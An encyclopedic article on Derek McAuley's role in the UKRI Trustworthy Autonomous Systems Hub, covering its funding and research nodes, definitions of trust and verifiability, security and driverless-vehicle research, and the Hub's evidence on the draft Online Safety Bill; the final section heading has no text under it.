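# Derek McAuley and the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

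## The Hub and McAuley's post in it

Derek McAuley is a British computer scientist who led the University of Nottingham's part in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, a research centre that three British universities set up in 2020 to study when people can rely on machines and software that make decisions for themselves. His field was computer networking. According to his personal web page, he earned a doctorate and held a lectureship at Cambridge, took a chair at Glasgow, returned to Cambridge in July 1997 to help found Microsoft's research laboratory there, and in July 2002 founded another for Intel, which closed during a year he spent with the company in Oregon. Two start-ups followed, XenSource and Netronome. In 2009 he moved to Nottingham, where he became Professor of Digital Economy and director of Horizon, an institute that studies digital technology across several disciplines.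 His technical work had by then led him into policy, and he later sat on the Furman panel, which reported to the Treasury on competition in digital markets.

### The programme

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes much of the government's research money, put £33 million into the TAS programme, which paid for a coordinating Hub and separate research projects called nodes, each on one aspect of trust. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, managed the programme. The University of Nottingham's launch announcement, *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (8 June 2020), put the Hub's budget at £12 million. Southampton led the Hub, with Nottingham and King's College London as partners. The Hub's director was Gopal Ramchurn, a Southampton professor of artificial intelligence who works on teams of robots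 and software agents. More than 60 organisations joined as outside partners, including BAE Systems, Boeing, AXA, JP Morgan, the BBC and the government's culture department. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* gives the start date as September 2020.

UKRI chose the nodes in a separate competition, and its call for proposals, as summarised in Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes*, treated them as "separate entities connected to the Hub". In November 2020, Ramchurn told Sean Riley on the Hub's podcast, in *What is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) anyway?*, that each node would study one question in depth. The Hub would organise events, bring in outside researchers and companies, deal with government and the public, train people, and run its own projects on topics the nodes did not cover.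 King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) says £4 million of the Hub's £11.7 million budget was for these "pump-priming" projects. A senior post in the Hub, such as McAuley's, therefore meant coordinating the nodes, and their findings should not be attributed to him.

The launch announcement promised seven nodes, but UKRI funded six. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, from later in 2020, lists them with their leaders:

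| Node | Leader | University |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammed Reza Mousavi | Leicester |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |

The missing subject is responsibility, which the original call had included at about £3 million, like the others. In February 2021 UKRI (2021) opened a new call on responsibility alone, offering up to £3 million split among as many as four grants, to run for 30 months from January 2022. Because the total matches the funding for one node, the call looks very much like the seventh node in another form, although UKRI did not describe it that way. One of the grants, worth over £559,000 according to the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*,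 went to philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists working on systems that can answer to the people who rely on them.

The Hub's own budget was given as £12 million in 2020, but Eike Schneiders, who worked on the Hub as a researcher, lists a grant of £14,069,722 in *Selected projects*. Neither Schneiders nor the universities' announcements explain the difference of about £2 million. A late extension or a different way of counting university overheads might account for it, but these are guesses.

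### Four terms

Nottingham's announcement defines an autonomous system as a technology that takes in information about its environment, learns, adapts and makes decisions with little or no human control. Software that decides on loans qualifies, as does a drone. Ramchurn told Riley that a washing machine is merely automated, because it follows fixed rules inside a closed drum and its owner knows what it will do. He contrasted it with software that plans a holiday by itself, choosing the place, route and departure time, which is autonomous because the traveller cannot tell beforehand what it will base its choices on. UKRI's looser definition allows for "varying levels of human control", so it can include a car that steers itself but requires the driver's hands on the wheel.

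Trust is an attitude held by the person or institution that relies on a system. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?* takes a common definition from Rousseau and colleagues (1998): the intention to accept vulnerability because one expects well of the other party. A driver who lets a satnav choose the route through an unfamiliar town trusts it in this sense. Ramchurn remarked that the same driver may go back to reading the road signs after the satnav has been slow to react to one missed turning.

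Trustworthiness is a property of the system and of those who build and run it, and consists of whatever justifies relying on the system. UKRI's list includes working as expected for the purpose, testing for consistency, attention to law and ethics, and meaningful oversight. A satnav with current maps, from a company that keeps the driver's movements private, has some claim to be trustworthy even if nobody trusts it. In practice, people's trust in a system can easily fail to match its trustworthiness. Ramchurn's example was the Nest thermostat, which learns what temperature a household likes. Members of a family like different temperatures, and a study found people turning the learning feature off, though nothing in Ramchurn's account suggests that the device was faulty.

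Verifiability is how far someone can show, by proof, testing or monitoring, that a system meets its stated requirements. An engineer can write down and check a requirement like "The door stays locked while there is water in the drum", but can't do the same for "Book me a holiday I will enjoy", at least not yet. Ramchurn pointed out that even a system that engineers have "tested to death" may still go wrong once many people are making decisions around it.

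### Project lead, then deputy director

In June 2020 Nottingham called McAuley "project lead at the University of Nottingham", and in November Ramchurn told Riley that McAuley led the Nottingham group. The group drew on computing, engineering, law, medicine, psychology and sociology. The title of deputy director appears in September 2021 in *Written evidence submitted by Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* (Ramchurn, Middleton and colleagues, 2021), a submission to Parliament on online safety that McAuley co-authored. The documents do not show whether McAuley held the title from the Hub's first day or acquired it during the following year.

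It is also unclear when the appointment ended. McAuley retired as director of Horizon in January 2024 and is now an emeritus professor. That March the programme held a two-day showcase in London. The printed schedule, the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), gives Carmine Ventre of King's as deputy director and Joel Fischer of Nottingham as research director, and does not mention McAuley. His Hub post may have ended when he retired from Horizon, but the schedule doesn't establish this, because it lists speakers and chairs rather than officers, and a Hub with three universities could well have had more than one deputy director.

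None of these documents sets out a deputy director's duties. McAuley led the Nottingham team, co-signed evidence and, according to TAS Security's *Advisory Group and Hub Liaison*, was one of three Hub contacts for the security node.

UKRI's successor programme, Responsible AI UK, runs for five years on £31 million. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* describes it as also led by Southampton, with Nottingham taking part. Responsible AI UK's *Annual Report 2023 24* (2024) lists Nottingham's Tom Rodden as chair of the executive management team. The evidence for McAuley's involvement is self-reported. McAuley's personal page mentions continuing work with both the TAS Hub and Responsible AI UK "in a freelance capacity" but gives no title or task.

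### From trust to adoption

The launch announcement includes a statement in McAuley's name alone. He said that "we are bombarded" with proposals for autonomous technologies, "from robot care workers to automated credit scoring". He called for urgent research so that engineers would build them "in ways that engender trust", since "only with adoption can they deliver the associated benefits to society".

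The argument is that a technology nobody uses benefits nobody, that people will not use what they do not trust, and that anyone who wants the benefits therefore has to build for trust. McAuley leaves the second step unstated, though the argument depends mostly on it. He claims only that there are no benefits without adoption, which is more modest than promising that adoption brings them. This is perhaps what one would expect from an engineer whose career, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Derek McAuley FREng*, "has been principally in industry", where an unused invention counts as a failure.

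Robot care workers fit the argument well. Suppose a care home buys a robot that lifts residents out of bed. A resident who lets it do so accepts physical vulnerability, because the robot could drop them, and a frightened resident will refuse. After enough refusals the home will stop using the robot, however good the engineering. (The Hub was still asking visitors about this in 2024, when the first stand at the showcase was titled "Would you trust a robot to care for you?") Even here, though, the buyer is the home, not the resident. A short-staffed home could install the robot and leave residents little choice, and its records would then show high adoption even though residents had little trust in the robot.

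With automated credit scoring, the bank normally adopts the system, and a loan applicant may have no way to avoid it except not to borrow. The bank needs to trust the scores because bad ones cost it money, but the applicant's trust hardly affects whether the system is used. Kate Devitt, in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, cites the slogan "No trust, no use" and then observes that people already rely on systems they do not trust. They agree to unreasonable privacy policies, for example, because they want the service. So McAuley's middle step holds only for people who can refuse the system.

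It may still hold for society as a whole. Horizon's description of the Hub opens with genetically modified crops and fracking, two industries that public opinion affected dramatically. Similarly, an angry public could get credit scoring restricted by law even though no single applicant can opt out. Public pressure of this kind is slower and less certain to work than a resident pushing a robot away. The Horizon text is unsigned, so it cannot be taken as McAuley's own answer, although McAuley directed the institute.

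A contact-tracing app supports the argument better than either of McAuley's examples, because it can only warn people about contacts who have also installed it, so its benefit depends directly on take-up. McAuley later wrote two papers with Dowthwaite and others on trust in the NHS COVID-19 app, one of which was a survey of its adoption.

A more serious difficulty is that people can come to trust a system that does not deserve it. A robot with a warm voice and a friendly face might "engender trust" and still drop people. McAuley's statement does not exclude that robot, because it mentions trust but not trustworthiness. The worry is plausible, since Ramchurn told Riley that people mostly expect these systems to be more intelligent than they are. McAuley knew the danger. The University of Nottingham's guide to its experts, *Professor Derek McAuley*, lists "the risks of naive adoption of technology"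 among his subjects. But the launch statement mentions adoption only as a way to gain benefits.

In the same announcement, but outside McAuley's quotation, the Hub replies that autonomous systems should be "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". This rules out both unsafe systems that people trust and safe ones that go unused because people don't trust them. McAuley later put his name to nearly the same words, which Ramchurn and colleagues used to describe the Hub in 2021. In its call that year, UKRI asked for systems that are "demonstrably trustworthy", which suggests that people should trust a system because they have seen evidence that it is sound. Riley wondered whether a certificate might achieve this. Ramchurn knew many people who would like a kite mark for autonomous systems, but thought that whether anyone trusted a given system would still depend on the setting, the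 users and the regulations.

The formula is less help when a system is well tested and people still dislike it. In 2023 Ramchurn suggested, in The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop ‘trustworthy’ AI*, that an AI system can be trustworthy in its technical functioning and yet not trusted, perhaps because it uses personal data in ways people would not want. That sounds like a fault in the system or in whoever runs it. By UKRI's fuller standard, which includes law, ethics and oversight, such a system may not be trustworthy at all, and the public would be right to avoid it. People applying for credit cannot avoid being scored, so winning their trust would change very little. It would help more to have somebody check that the scores are accurate and fair, with the power to stop the bank using them if they are not.

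## Driverless vehicles, robots and verification

McAuley's documented link to the programme's work on vehicles is his listing as a Hub liaison for its security node, TAS-S. The node's annual report for 2021–2022 lists three such liaisons: McAuley, and Luca Viganò and Jose Such of King's College London (TAS-S, 2022). In the report's one sentence on the arrangement, the node's staff wrote that they were "in regular contact" with the three so that the node would work closely with the Hub. Strategic advice came from a separate group of six outsiders, among them Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars.

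In 2022 the node and the Hub held a workshop with the defence and electronics company Thales, which led to an article and a short film about security. The node's researchers also took posters and demonstrations to the programme's general meeting that July. Liaisons may well have helped with such events, but TAS-S does not name McAuley in its accounts of them, and its entry on the liaisons records no meeting he called or advice he gave. We therefore know that McAuley held the post, but not what he did in it. In its final report, TAS-S (2024) lists the academics, students and managers who worked on the node from 2020 to 2024, and McAuley is not among them.

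McAuley's publication list has no paper from 2020 onwards on vehicles, robots or verification. He updates it mostly from what Google and Microsoft have found about him, so it could easily be incomplete, but dblp's *BibTeX records*, from an independent index of computer science, list none either. The papers there deal with home networks, privacy, crowdsourcing and fraud detection. The closest to the node's work are on security in the home, including a 2021 article with Stanislaw Piasecki and Lachlan Urquhart on smart-home cybercrime and a 2022 paper on home networks with McAuley as first author. That expertise may be why the Hub paired him with the security node, though TAS-S gives no reason.

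There is even less on robots. McAuley's launch statement mentions "robot care workers", but only as an example in an argument about adoption. His colleagues at Nottingham studied robots for the Hub. One of them, Gisela Reyes-Cruz, describes research on how people work with and trust robots, including telepresence robots, which let a person be present in a distant room. McAuley led the group, but the credit for this work belongs to those colleagues.

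### The security node's research

The node's researchers, at Lancaster and Cranfield universities, divided their work into three strands called "usage", "operations" and "user". These labels overlap, so the strands are easier to distinguish by the problems they addressed.

The usage strand dealt mainly with machines that learn and decide while under attack. For example, a fleet of drones may train one shared model, with each drone sending in updates but not its raw data. An attacker who controls one drone can send false updates and spoil the model for all of them. The Lancaster researchers built a system that checks for suspicious updates, using fixed rules and a second learned model, and then weights the remaining updates by how similar they are. They also worked on detecting images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, and tested their defences on a system that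 recognises runways for landing.

Researchers in the operations strand studied navigation and communication. A false satellite signal can lead a drone off course, so the Cranfield team had the drone check its position against cameras and motion sensors. Two drones can secure their radio link by making a secret key from random fluctuations in the channel between them, which an eavesdropper elsewhere does not receive in the same form. But Zhuangkun Wei, Weisi Guo and a colleague showed that an attacker with a reflecting surface near the drones can add fluctuations and use them to work out part of the key. Wei and Guo then proposed generating keys from how the drones in a swarm move together. In another attack, Guo and a colleague designed clothing patterns that hide the wearer from image-recognition software even as the fabric stretches and the body turns. TAS-S calls this a significant threat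 to the safety of autonomous vehicles.

In the user strand, Lisa Dorn and Anders af Wåhlberg, psychologists at Cranfield, gave a questionnaire to more than 300 people to test rival theories of where trust in autonomous systems comes from. Personality, age, sex and education made no significant difference. Trust correlated with experience of such systems and with trust in their manufacturers and regulators. A carmaker may therefore gain more trust from a regulator people believe in than from a friendly dashboard, although the correlation doesn't show whether trust in the regulator or trust in the system came first.

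Dorn and af Wåhlberg also looked at electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Published estimates of how much it cut certain crashes ranged from 38 to 77 per cent. The two researchers checked American data on fatal crashes from 1991 to 2021 and found that these crashes were generally falling before stability control was introduced, and fell more slowly afterwards. Any effect was much smaller than projected. They suggest that safer drivers may have bought it first, and that drivers may take more risks once they have it. Adoption may be necessary for the benefits, as McAuley argued at the launch, but it does not guarantee them, even on the huge scale seen with stability control.

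### National Highways

The user strand's main partner was National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads. At a first workshop in January 2022, its staff went through their projects on connected and autonomous vehicles, self-driving construction machinery, digital roads and cybersecurity. They and the researchers then made a "value map", a diagram of how the company's priorities and problems were connected. A second workshop in May focused on how the organisation would adapt and how it should involve the public.

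According to TAS-S, the project had held three workshops and interviewed eight members of staff by the end. In one workshop, staff played an online card game in which they had to agree on the ethical principles that mattered most to their work. In the last, they tried "backcasting", which means describing a desired future and then working backwards to the steps that would lead there. The researchers wanted to get people thinking, and had made clear that they were not auditing ethics or security. Participants said the sessions let them discuss questions that the company's internal divisions usually kept apart. But the project could not establish whether any particular vehicle or machine was safe.

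TAS-S's most concrete findings came from a survey of 429 members of National Highways' customer panel in October and November 2022, and from four focus groups that followed. In the survey, 57 per cent opposed driverless vehicles and about one in five supported them. A majority also worried about self-driving machines doing roadworks, though TAS-S gives the figure as "around two thirds" in one place and three in five in another. Many of the worries had little to do with the technology itself: 28 per cent were about how other people might use it, 12 per cent about loss of attention and 9 per cent about jobs. TAS-S calls these "socially motivated threats" and argues that discussions of security should include them.

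These figures come from a road company's customer panel, whose members may not be typical of the public, and most of them had presumably never ridden in a driverless car. Dorn and af Wåhlberg found that trust is associated with experience, so opinion could shift once people have tried one. But experience alone may not remove an objection raised in the focus groups, where one participant suspected that car companies cared only about sales and another asked who would want to make sure that everyone was "safe and secure".

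TAS-S concluded that people have a right to say no to autonomous systems and that organisations should support it. The right is limited with driverless cars, because a driver who declines to buy one still has to share the motorway with them. That driver is in much the same position as the loan applicant whose bank uses automated scoring.

### What a car should record

The workshops made National Highways' staff realise that their company might shift from building and maintaining roads to managing data. Much of that data would come from vehicles, and some of it would matter most after a crash. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *RoAD (Responsible AV Data) project receives funding from TAS programme*, an Oxford project on this subject received money from the Hub's pump-priming fund. Marina Jirotka led it, with Lars Kunze and Pericle Salvini from the institute, Jo-Ann Pattinson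 of Leeds and Paul Luff of King's College London. The institute does not list McAuley as a member of the team, though he and Jirotka co-wrote a 2021 paper on an unrelated subject, algorithms and young people's well-being.

The RoAD (Responsible AV Data) team planned to find out what the data recorder, or "black box", in an automated vehicle (AV) should store to be useful in an inquiry. They would also examine the ethical and legal risks of collecting the data, test whether the data sets were useful in law, and ask the public whether they would accept the recorders. Jirotka called access to accident data "a fundamental requirement" for making the vehicles safe and trustworthy. The announcement contains no results.

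It is hard to choose which data a driverless car should record. If a car hits a pedestrian at dusk, for example, a record of speed and braking would show that the car did not slow down, but not why. The software may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected her but predicted that she would wait at the kerb. To tell these apart, an investigator needs a record of what the software detected and predicted, as well as video to check the detections against what was in the street.

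In *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), the UK Government's advisers at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation recommended something similar. Companies would design their vehicles so that someone could reconstruct the key decisions before any collision or near miss, "however caused". They would also share safety data on request, in a common format, with regulators, crash investigators and rival firms. The recommendations were meant to guide legislation that had not yet been written, so they should not be read as current law.

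Recording for investigations intrudes on privacy. Nobody can predict which part of a journey investigators will need, so the car has to record all of it, and its cameras will film everyone it passes. The advisers wanted companies to anonymise faces at the moment of capture, before any other processing. That protects passers-by but might destroy evidence, because an investigator may be unable to tell from a blurred face whether a pedestrian had seen the car. The advisers also asked the Home Office to explain how the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs state surveillance, would apply to these companies. They evidently expected that the police or the security services might want the recordings too.

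A recorder that overwrites its data every few minutes unless something goes wrong would avoid most of this. It would work well enough for collisions, which a sensor can detect. To keep recordings of near misses, somebody would first have to define a near miss precisely enough for a computer to detect it.

### Why verification needs a specification

The same difficulty affects every method of checking an autonomous system. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) starts from the point that proof, testing and monitoring all need a specification, a statement of what the system must do that is exact enough to check against. An engineer compares the specification with a model of the system in a proof, with one run of the system in a test, and with the system as it operates in monitoring. Without a specification, an engineer could watch a car drive for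 a year and have no way to judge whether it drove correctly. The paper grew out of a workshop in September 2021 and has fifteen authors from across the programme, not including McAuley.

Engineers can usually write the requirements for conventional software before they write the program, but a learned system gets its behaviour from training on examples. Sometimes the only requirement is that the system should match what people do. Software that reads medical scans, for example, has to agree with expert radiologists, who have never fully written down what they look for. Such software can meet the requirement for bad reasons. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a system that met it by appearing to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but was relying on irrelevant features of the images.

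The written rules of driving are meant for human drivers. Rule 163 of the Highway Code says that a driver who has overtaken should return to the left promptly, but without cutting in. Learners find out what this means from instructors and other drivers' reactions. An engineer has to turn it into distances and speeds, which depend on what the car behind does next. Following the rules strictly may not be enough either. In a market square where people keep wandering across the road, the safest car would wait until everybody has gone, which might take all day.

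Existing aviation standards assume that engineers can finalise the requirements before the first flight. This does not suit systems that keep learning after they leave the factory, such as a drone learning to land in gusty wind. The authors want new standards under which certification would continue while a system is in use.

Even a requirement that looks complete can leave something out. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Engineers can give this requirement to a program that tries to construct a controller guaranteed to satisfy it, whatever happens around the robot. The program reports that no such controller exists, because nothing in its input rules out a wall that moves and hits the robot. Adding the assumption that walls cannot move removes this problem, but the guarantee then holds only if the walls stay still. It would not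 cover a moving sliding door if the engineers counted that as a wall. People make such assumptions from common sense without noticing. An engineer can probably list most of them for a warehouse, but this is much harder for a public road, where the assumptions concern other drivers.

The verifiability node set out to combine verification methods. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) argue that no single technique can cover everything from a robot's motors to its decisions. They worked on a common mathematical framework for joining the results of several techniques, using a firefighting drone and a robotic arm that helps people to dress as test cases. They also worked with the security node, focusing their checks on the parts of a system where that node had found threats. They eventually hoped for a kind of app store in which each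 component would come with evidence that it had passed its checks.

Mousavi and colleagues want to verify both that a system is reliable and that it makes its decisions for the user's benefit, which they call "beneficiality". They point out that nobody would want the robot in *The Terminator* to be more reliable. Beneficiality is a sensible addition, but it makes the specification harder to write. It is easy to check that a robot has pulled a sleeve up to a patient's shoulder, but a specification of the patient's benefit also has to cover times when the patient would rather stay in pyjamas.

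A less demanding approach is to check what the designers considered. Dorn sat on the international committee that wrote ISO 39003, a standard published in July 2023 on ethical considerations in the safety of fully autonomous vehicles. A manufacturer can use it to declare that its designers considered a set of ethical issues. This is a little like the kite mark that Ramchurn said many people wanted. But the manufacturer certifies itself, and the standard contains no guidance on what the vehicle should decide, so a company could follow it and still sell a car that cuts in.

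## Evidence to Parliament on the draft Online Safety Bill

In September 2021 the Hub sent written evidence to Parliament's joint committee on the draft Online Safety Bill. It was one of two responses to UK lawmaking that McAuley, by then a deputy director, co-signed that year; the other was about data protection. *A Response to Draft Online Safety Bill* (Ramchurn, Middleton et al., 2021) made four recommendations. It has six authors and does not record who drafted which part. Stuart Middleton worked on software that analyses language, Helena Webb had studied how harmful content spreads on social media, Richard Hyde was a professor of law, and Justyna Lisinska had written a doctoral thesis on political discussion on Facebook. Their fields are all closer to the text than McAuley's work on networks. McAuley therefore endorsed the recommendations, but there is no basis for crediting him with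 any particular one.

### What the draft Bill proposed

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published the *Draft Online Safety Bill* in May 2021. It covered search engines and "user-to-user" services, where people can see what other users post. Each provider would have to assess the risks on its service and take proportionate steps to reduce them, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the providers. Every provider would have to assess illegal content. Services that children were likely to use would also have to assess content harmful to children, and the platforms with the greatest reach and risk would have to assess legal content that was harmful to adults. In its evidence to the committee, the government (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Home Office) stressed that the Bill focused on companies' systems and processes rather than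 on removing individual posts.

Ministers would list some kinds of harmful content in regulations. For any other content, the provider would have to judge whether it posed a material risk of a "significant adverse physical or psychological impact" on a child of ordinary sensibilities.

The submission does not explain why a centre for autonomous systems was answering questions about social media, but it is fairly clear that the software platforms use fits the Hub's definition of an autonomous system. Nobody can read everything posted on a large platform, so companies use AI to filter posts and pick out those that a human moderator should see. Other algorithms rank what each user is shown. The committee had also asked directly what part algorithms play in spreading or reducing harmful content.

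### Harm that builds up

Aggregated harm is done by many items of content together, none of which would count as harmful alone. Ramchurn and colleagues gave two examples, bullying that continues for a year and niche forums that promote suicide.

In a hypothetical case, a thirteen-year-old gets 400 messages from classmates over a year, such as "nobody saved you a seat" and "are you really wearing that?" The platform's software scores each message for harmfulness from 0 to 1 and sends anything above 0.8 to a moderator. The worst message scores 0.4, so the software flags none of them. The scores are reasonable, because each message on its own is only ordinary unkindness. To detect the bullying, the platform would have to add up what reaches the same child, perhaps by alerting someone once she has received 50 messages scoring above 0.2 within three months. If most of the messages score that high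 and arrive at a steady rate, she will pass the limit in about two months. Counting by sender would work less well, since thirty classmates might have sent about thirteen messages each. Either count would also flag friends who insult each other for fun.

The submission cited research linking cyberbullying to depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and treated the link as probably causal. It did not separate the effect of many mild messages from that of a few vicious ones, so the research supports its general concern better than it supports this mechanism.

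They proposed adding a line to the children's risk assessment about prolonged exposure to low-level harmful content, or exposure to it within closed groups. They proposed the same line for the adults' assessment, where its reference to children was presumably a mistake. They could have made a stronger case by citing the draft itself. Under clause 41, a provider had to treat a post as illegal if it amounted to an offence when "taken together" with other content on the service. The test for legal content harmful to children had no such wording. It covered how many users might see an item and how fast it might spread, but not how much of this content might reach one child.

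The proposal left Ofcom to decide what "low-level" and "an extended time period" meant, and critics already thought the draft too vague. Carnegie UK Trust's *How is legal but harmful defined and addressed?* noted that the draft did not define "significant", and that too high a threshold would greatly limit what this part of the law could do. By contrast, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2021) argued in evidence to a different parliamentary committee that September that the definition of harm was broad enough to include an offensive joke. Identifying content that falls below an unclear threshold is harder still. In the Hub's favour, a risk assessment does not by itself require anyone to delete content. But the draft also required providers to manage the risks they found, so a vague entry in the assessment would have had practical effects.

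Privacy is a bigger problem. Big Brother Watch warned that the Bill would compel companies to watch their users more closely, and wanted it to exclude private messages. To catch the bullying in the example, the platform has to score every message the girl receives and keep the scores for months. McAuley and his co-authors did not discuss this. He had published on privacy, but nothing shows whether he raised it during the drafting. It would be less intrusive for a moderator to read the earlier messages only after she reports one, but this only works if she is willing to report it.

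Parliament went some way towards the Hub's position. Under section 234 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, harm includes "cumulative harm", which can arise when someone repeatedly encounters content of one kind, or encounters several kinds in combination. This applies whether one or several users send the content or an algorithm serves it. The definition fits the 400 messages well. It does not use the terms "low-level" or "extended", and because it is part of the general definition of harm, it applies to nearly the whole Act. The Act does not appear to require the adults' assessment, since Ofcom (2026) describes only two required assessments, one for illegal content and one for content harmful to children.

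The similarity does not show that the Hub caused the change. The committee had more than 200 written submissions and 50 witnesses before it reported in December 2021, according to the children's rights charity 5Rights. Any of them could have made the same point, and no official text attributes the wording to the Hub.

Ofcom's *Children’s Risk Assessment Guidance and Children’s Risk Profiles* (2025) repeats the definition of cumulative harm. Providers must rate the risk from each kind of content, including bullying, as negligible, low, medium or high. Ofcom added content that shames people for their bodies and content that promotes depression and despair, neither of which Parliament had listed. The first is close to one of the Hub's examples, edited pictures of idealised bodies.

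Providers have been slow to apply this. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) found "notable issues" in the 104 assessment records it collected in the first year. According to the *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) from the Molly Rose Foundation, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, Ofcom said that several providers with recommender systems had failed to explain how they reduced cumulative exposure. The briefing also reports that no platform had rated itself high risk for suicide or self-harm content. BOL News' *UK regulator claims TikTok, YouTube remain unsafe for children* reports that Ofcom has seen little overall reduction in children's exposure to harmful content since the new rules took effect in July 2025.

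### When the posts change and the software does not

The Hub's third recommendation was about the AI used for filtering. Ramchurn and colleagues explained that such models need 100,000 or more examples, which developers mostly take from existing collections. These collections have biases. Old news articles contain dated opinions, and some sets of face photographs consist mostly of white American men. Engineers usually look for bias by checking the model's results on test examples, but this shows little about how the model handles content unlike those examples.

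Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier misjudges 2 per cent of posts in standard English and 20 per cent of posts in a slang that was rare in its training data. The company tests it when almost everyone on the platform writes standard English, and records an error rate of 2 per cent. Later, people who use the slang come to write half the posts. The error rate is now 11 per cent, the average of the two rates, and ten in every eleven mistakes affect the newcomers' posts. The software has not changed, but the old assessment is now wrong about how often it makes mistakes and whose posts it misjudges. A drone that keeps learning after certification raises a similar problem, though in that case the machine itself changes.

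The draft Bill required a new assessment before any significant change to a service's "design or operation". The evidence to Parliament proposed adding significant changes in the type or volume of content. It was right about type. Its claim that a change of scale can also trigger new bias is weaker, because ten times as many posts from the same sort of people should produce ten times as many mistakes, with no change in the error rate. The extra mistakes might overwhelm the moderators, which is a good reason to reassess, but they aren't a new bias. But growth often brings in new kinds of user, so volume could serve as a warning sign.

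The amendment had two drafting problems. It changed only the duty on illegal content, although the draft had the same trigger for the children's assessment, so the amendment would not have applied to bullying that is legal. It would also have required an assessment "before making" the change, but the change often comes from users, who take up new slang or start posting about a riot without warning. The draft's separate duty to keep assessments up to date suits those cases better.

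The Act kept the narrower trigger. Under section 11 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a provider must carry out a further children's assessment before making a significant change to the service's design or operation, and Ofcom describes the same rule for illegal content. The examples of significant changes in Ofcom's 2025 guidance include a new machine-learning model in a recommender system, a different approach to moderation, and a change in the number or ages of the children expected, but not a rise in the volume of posts. Ofcom also recommends a review at least every twelve months, partly because children's behaviour changes even when the service stays the same. In the slang example, the classifier's error rate could stay at 11 per cent for most of a year before the problem was found in a scheduled review.

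More frequent assessments cost money, and the evidence did not discuss who would pay for them. Under the proposed amendment, a hobby forum whose posts trebled after a mention on television might have had to repeat its assessment. The government had said that low-risk platforms with few UK users would face a minimal burden, and expected the law to cover fewer than 3 per cent of UK businesses. Ofcom's guidance is also more lenient towards small services, which need a much larger change than big ones before they have to reassess. Even so, Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK’s Online Safety Act* records that some services shut down rather than try to comply. The maximum penalty, £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, may well frighten a volunteer running a forum.

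A blanket exemption for small services would, however, also cover the niche forums that worried the Hub. One of Ofcom's hypothetical cases is an eating disorder support forum with only 50,000 monthly UK users. Its provider rates it high risk because harmful posts are common and moderators are slow to remove them.

### Misinformation

Earlier proposals had included misinformation that harms society at large, but the government left it out of the draft Bill. The committee asked whether this was right. Ramchurn and colleagues thought it was, although they spent much of their answer explaining how serious the problem is. Rumours spread when people are uneasy and short of facts, and online they can spread too fast for journalists or the police to correct. "Clickbait factories" use automated accounts to push false stories up the lists of trending topics. They also cited a 2017 survey in which 28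 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 said social media was their main source of news.

They were reluctant for the Bill to cover misinformation because a workable rule would be hard to write. It is hard to measure how misinformation affects votes or health. If the law made companies delete misleading posts, the companies would have to decide what was misleading without clear criteria, and might keep their reasons confidential. They would accept a Bill that covered misinformation only if the government could define the misleading content that leads to societal harm, and could protect free expression by monitoring what companies removed.

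This is a stricter standard than they applied to aggregated harm, where they were content for Ofcom to supply the definitions later. They may have thought wrongly deleting political speech was worse than wrongly raising an alarm about a child, but they did not say so.

They also treated removal as the main remedy, even though they blamed speed and reach. Limiting automated accounts, or how many people can receive a forwarded post at once, would slow a rumour without anyone having to judge whether it was true. The joint committee was interested in this approach. Stephen Kinsella, of the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, described the committee's proposal for a mandatory code on safe design, which he thought could make platforms deal with at least part of the disinformation problem.

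Section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* creates a false communications offence, which applies to anyone who, without reasonable excuse, sends a message they know to be false, intending to cause its likely audience "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm. The offence deals with the problem of definition by covering very little. Someone who passes on a false cure in good faith does not commit it, and the owner of a clickbait business could argue that they only wanted advertising money.

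The debate has since moved on to generative AI. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports that a committee of MPs asked for legislation covering generative AI platforms to protect people from misinformation, but the government declined. The MPs also blamed business models that reward engaging content whether or not it is true, another complaint about design.

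### Media literacy

The last recommendation was about teaching people to judge what they see online. Ramchurn and colleagues welcomed Ofcom's educational work but argued that lessons in schools would not reach older people, and that younger people could be misled too. They mentioned that people who believed a prank website had accused a London restaurant of serving human meat. They wanted Ofcom to be free to pursue "all initiatives (not only educational)", including work with public service broadcasters, and to judge campaigns by better measures than views or likes.

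The evidence treated the draft as confining Ofcom to education, which seems too narrow a reading. Clause 103 required Ofcom to take whatever steps it considered appropriate to improve media literacy, and to encourage technology that indicates how reliable material is. A later subsection listed educational initiatives after the words "in particular", which normally introduce an example rather than a limit. The recommendation's useful points, about different audiences and better measurement, did not need a change in the law.

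Section 11 of the Act also requires platforms, when they assess the risks to children, to consider how their measures to promote users' media literacy affect those risks. The draft bill's list of factors for this assessment did not mention media literacy. A platform that shows children a warning about edited photographs, for example, must now consider whether the warning affects the risks they face.

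## Automated decisions, data protection and legal responsibility

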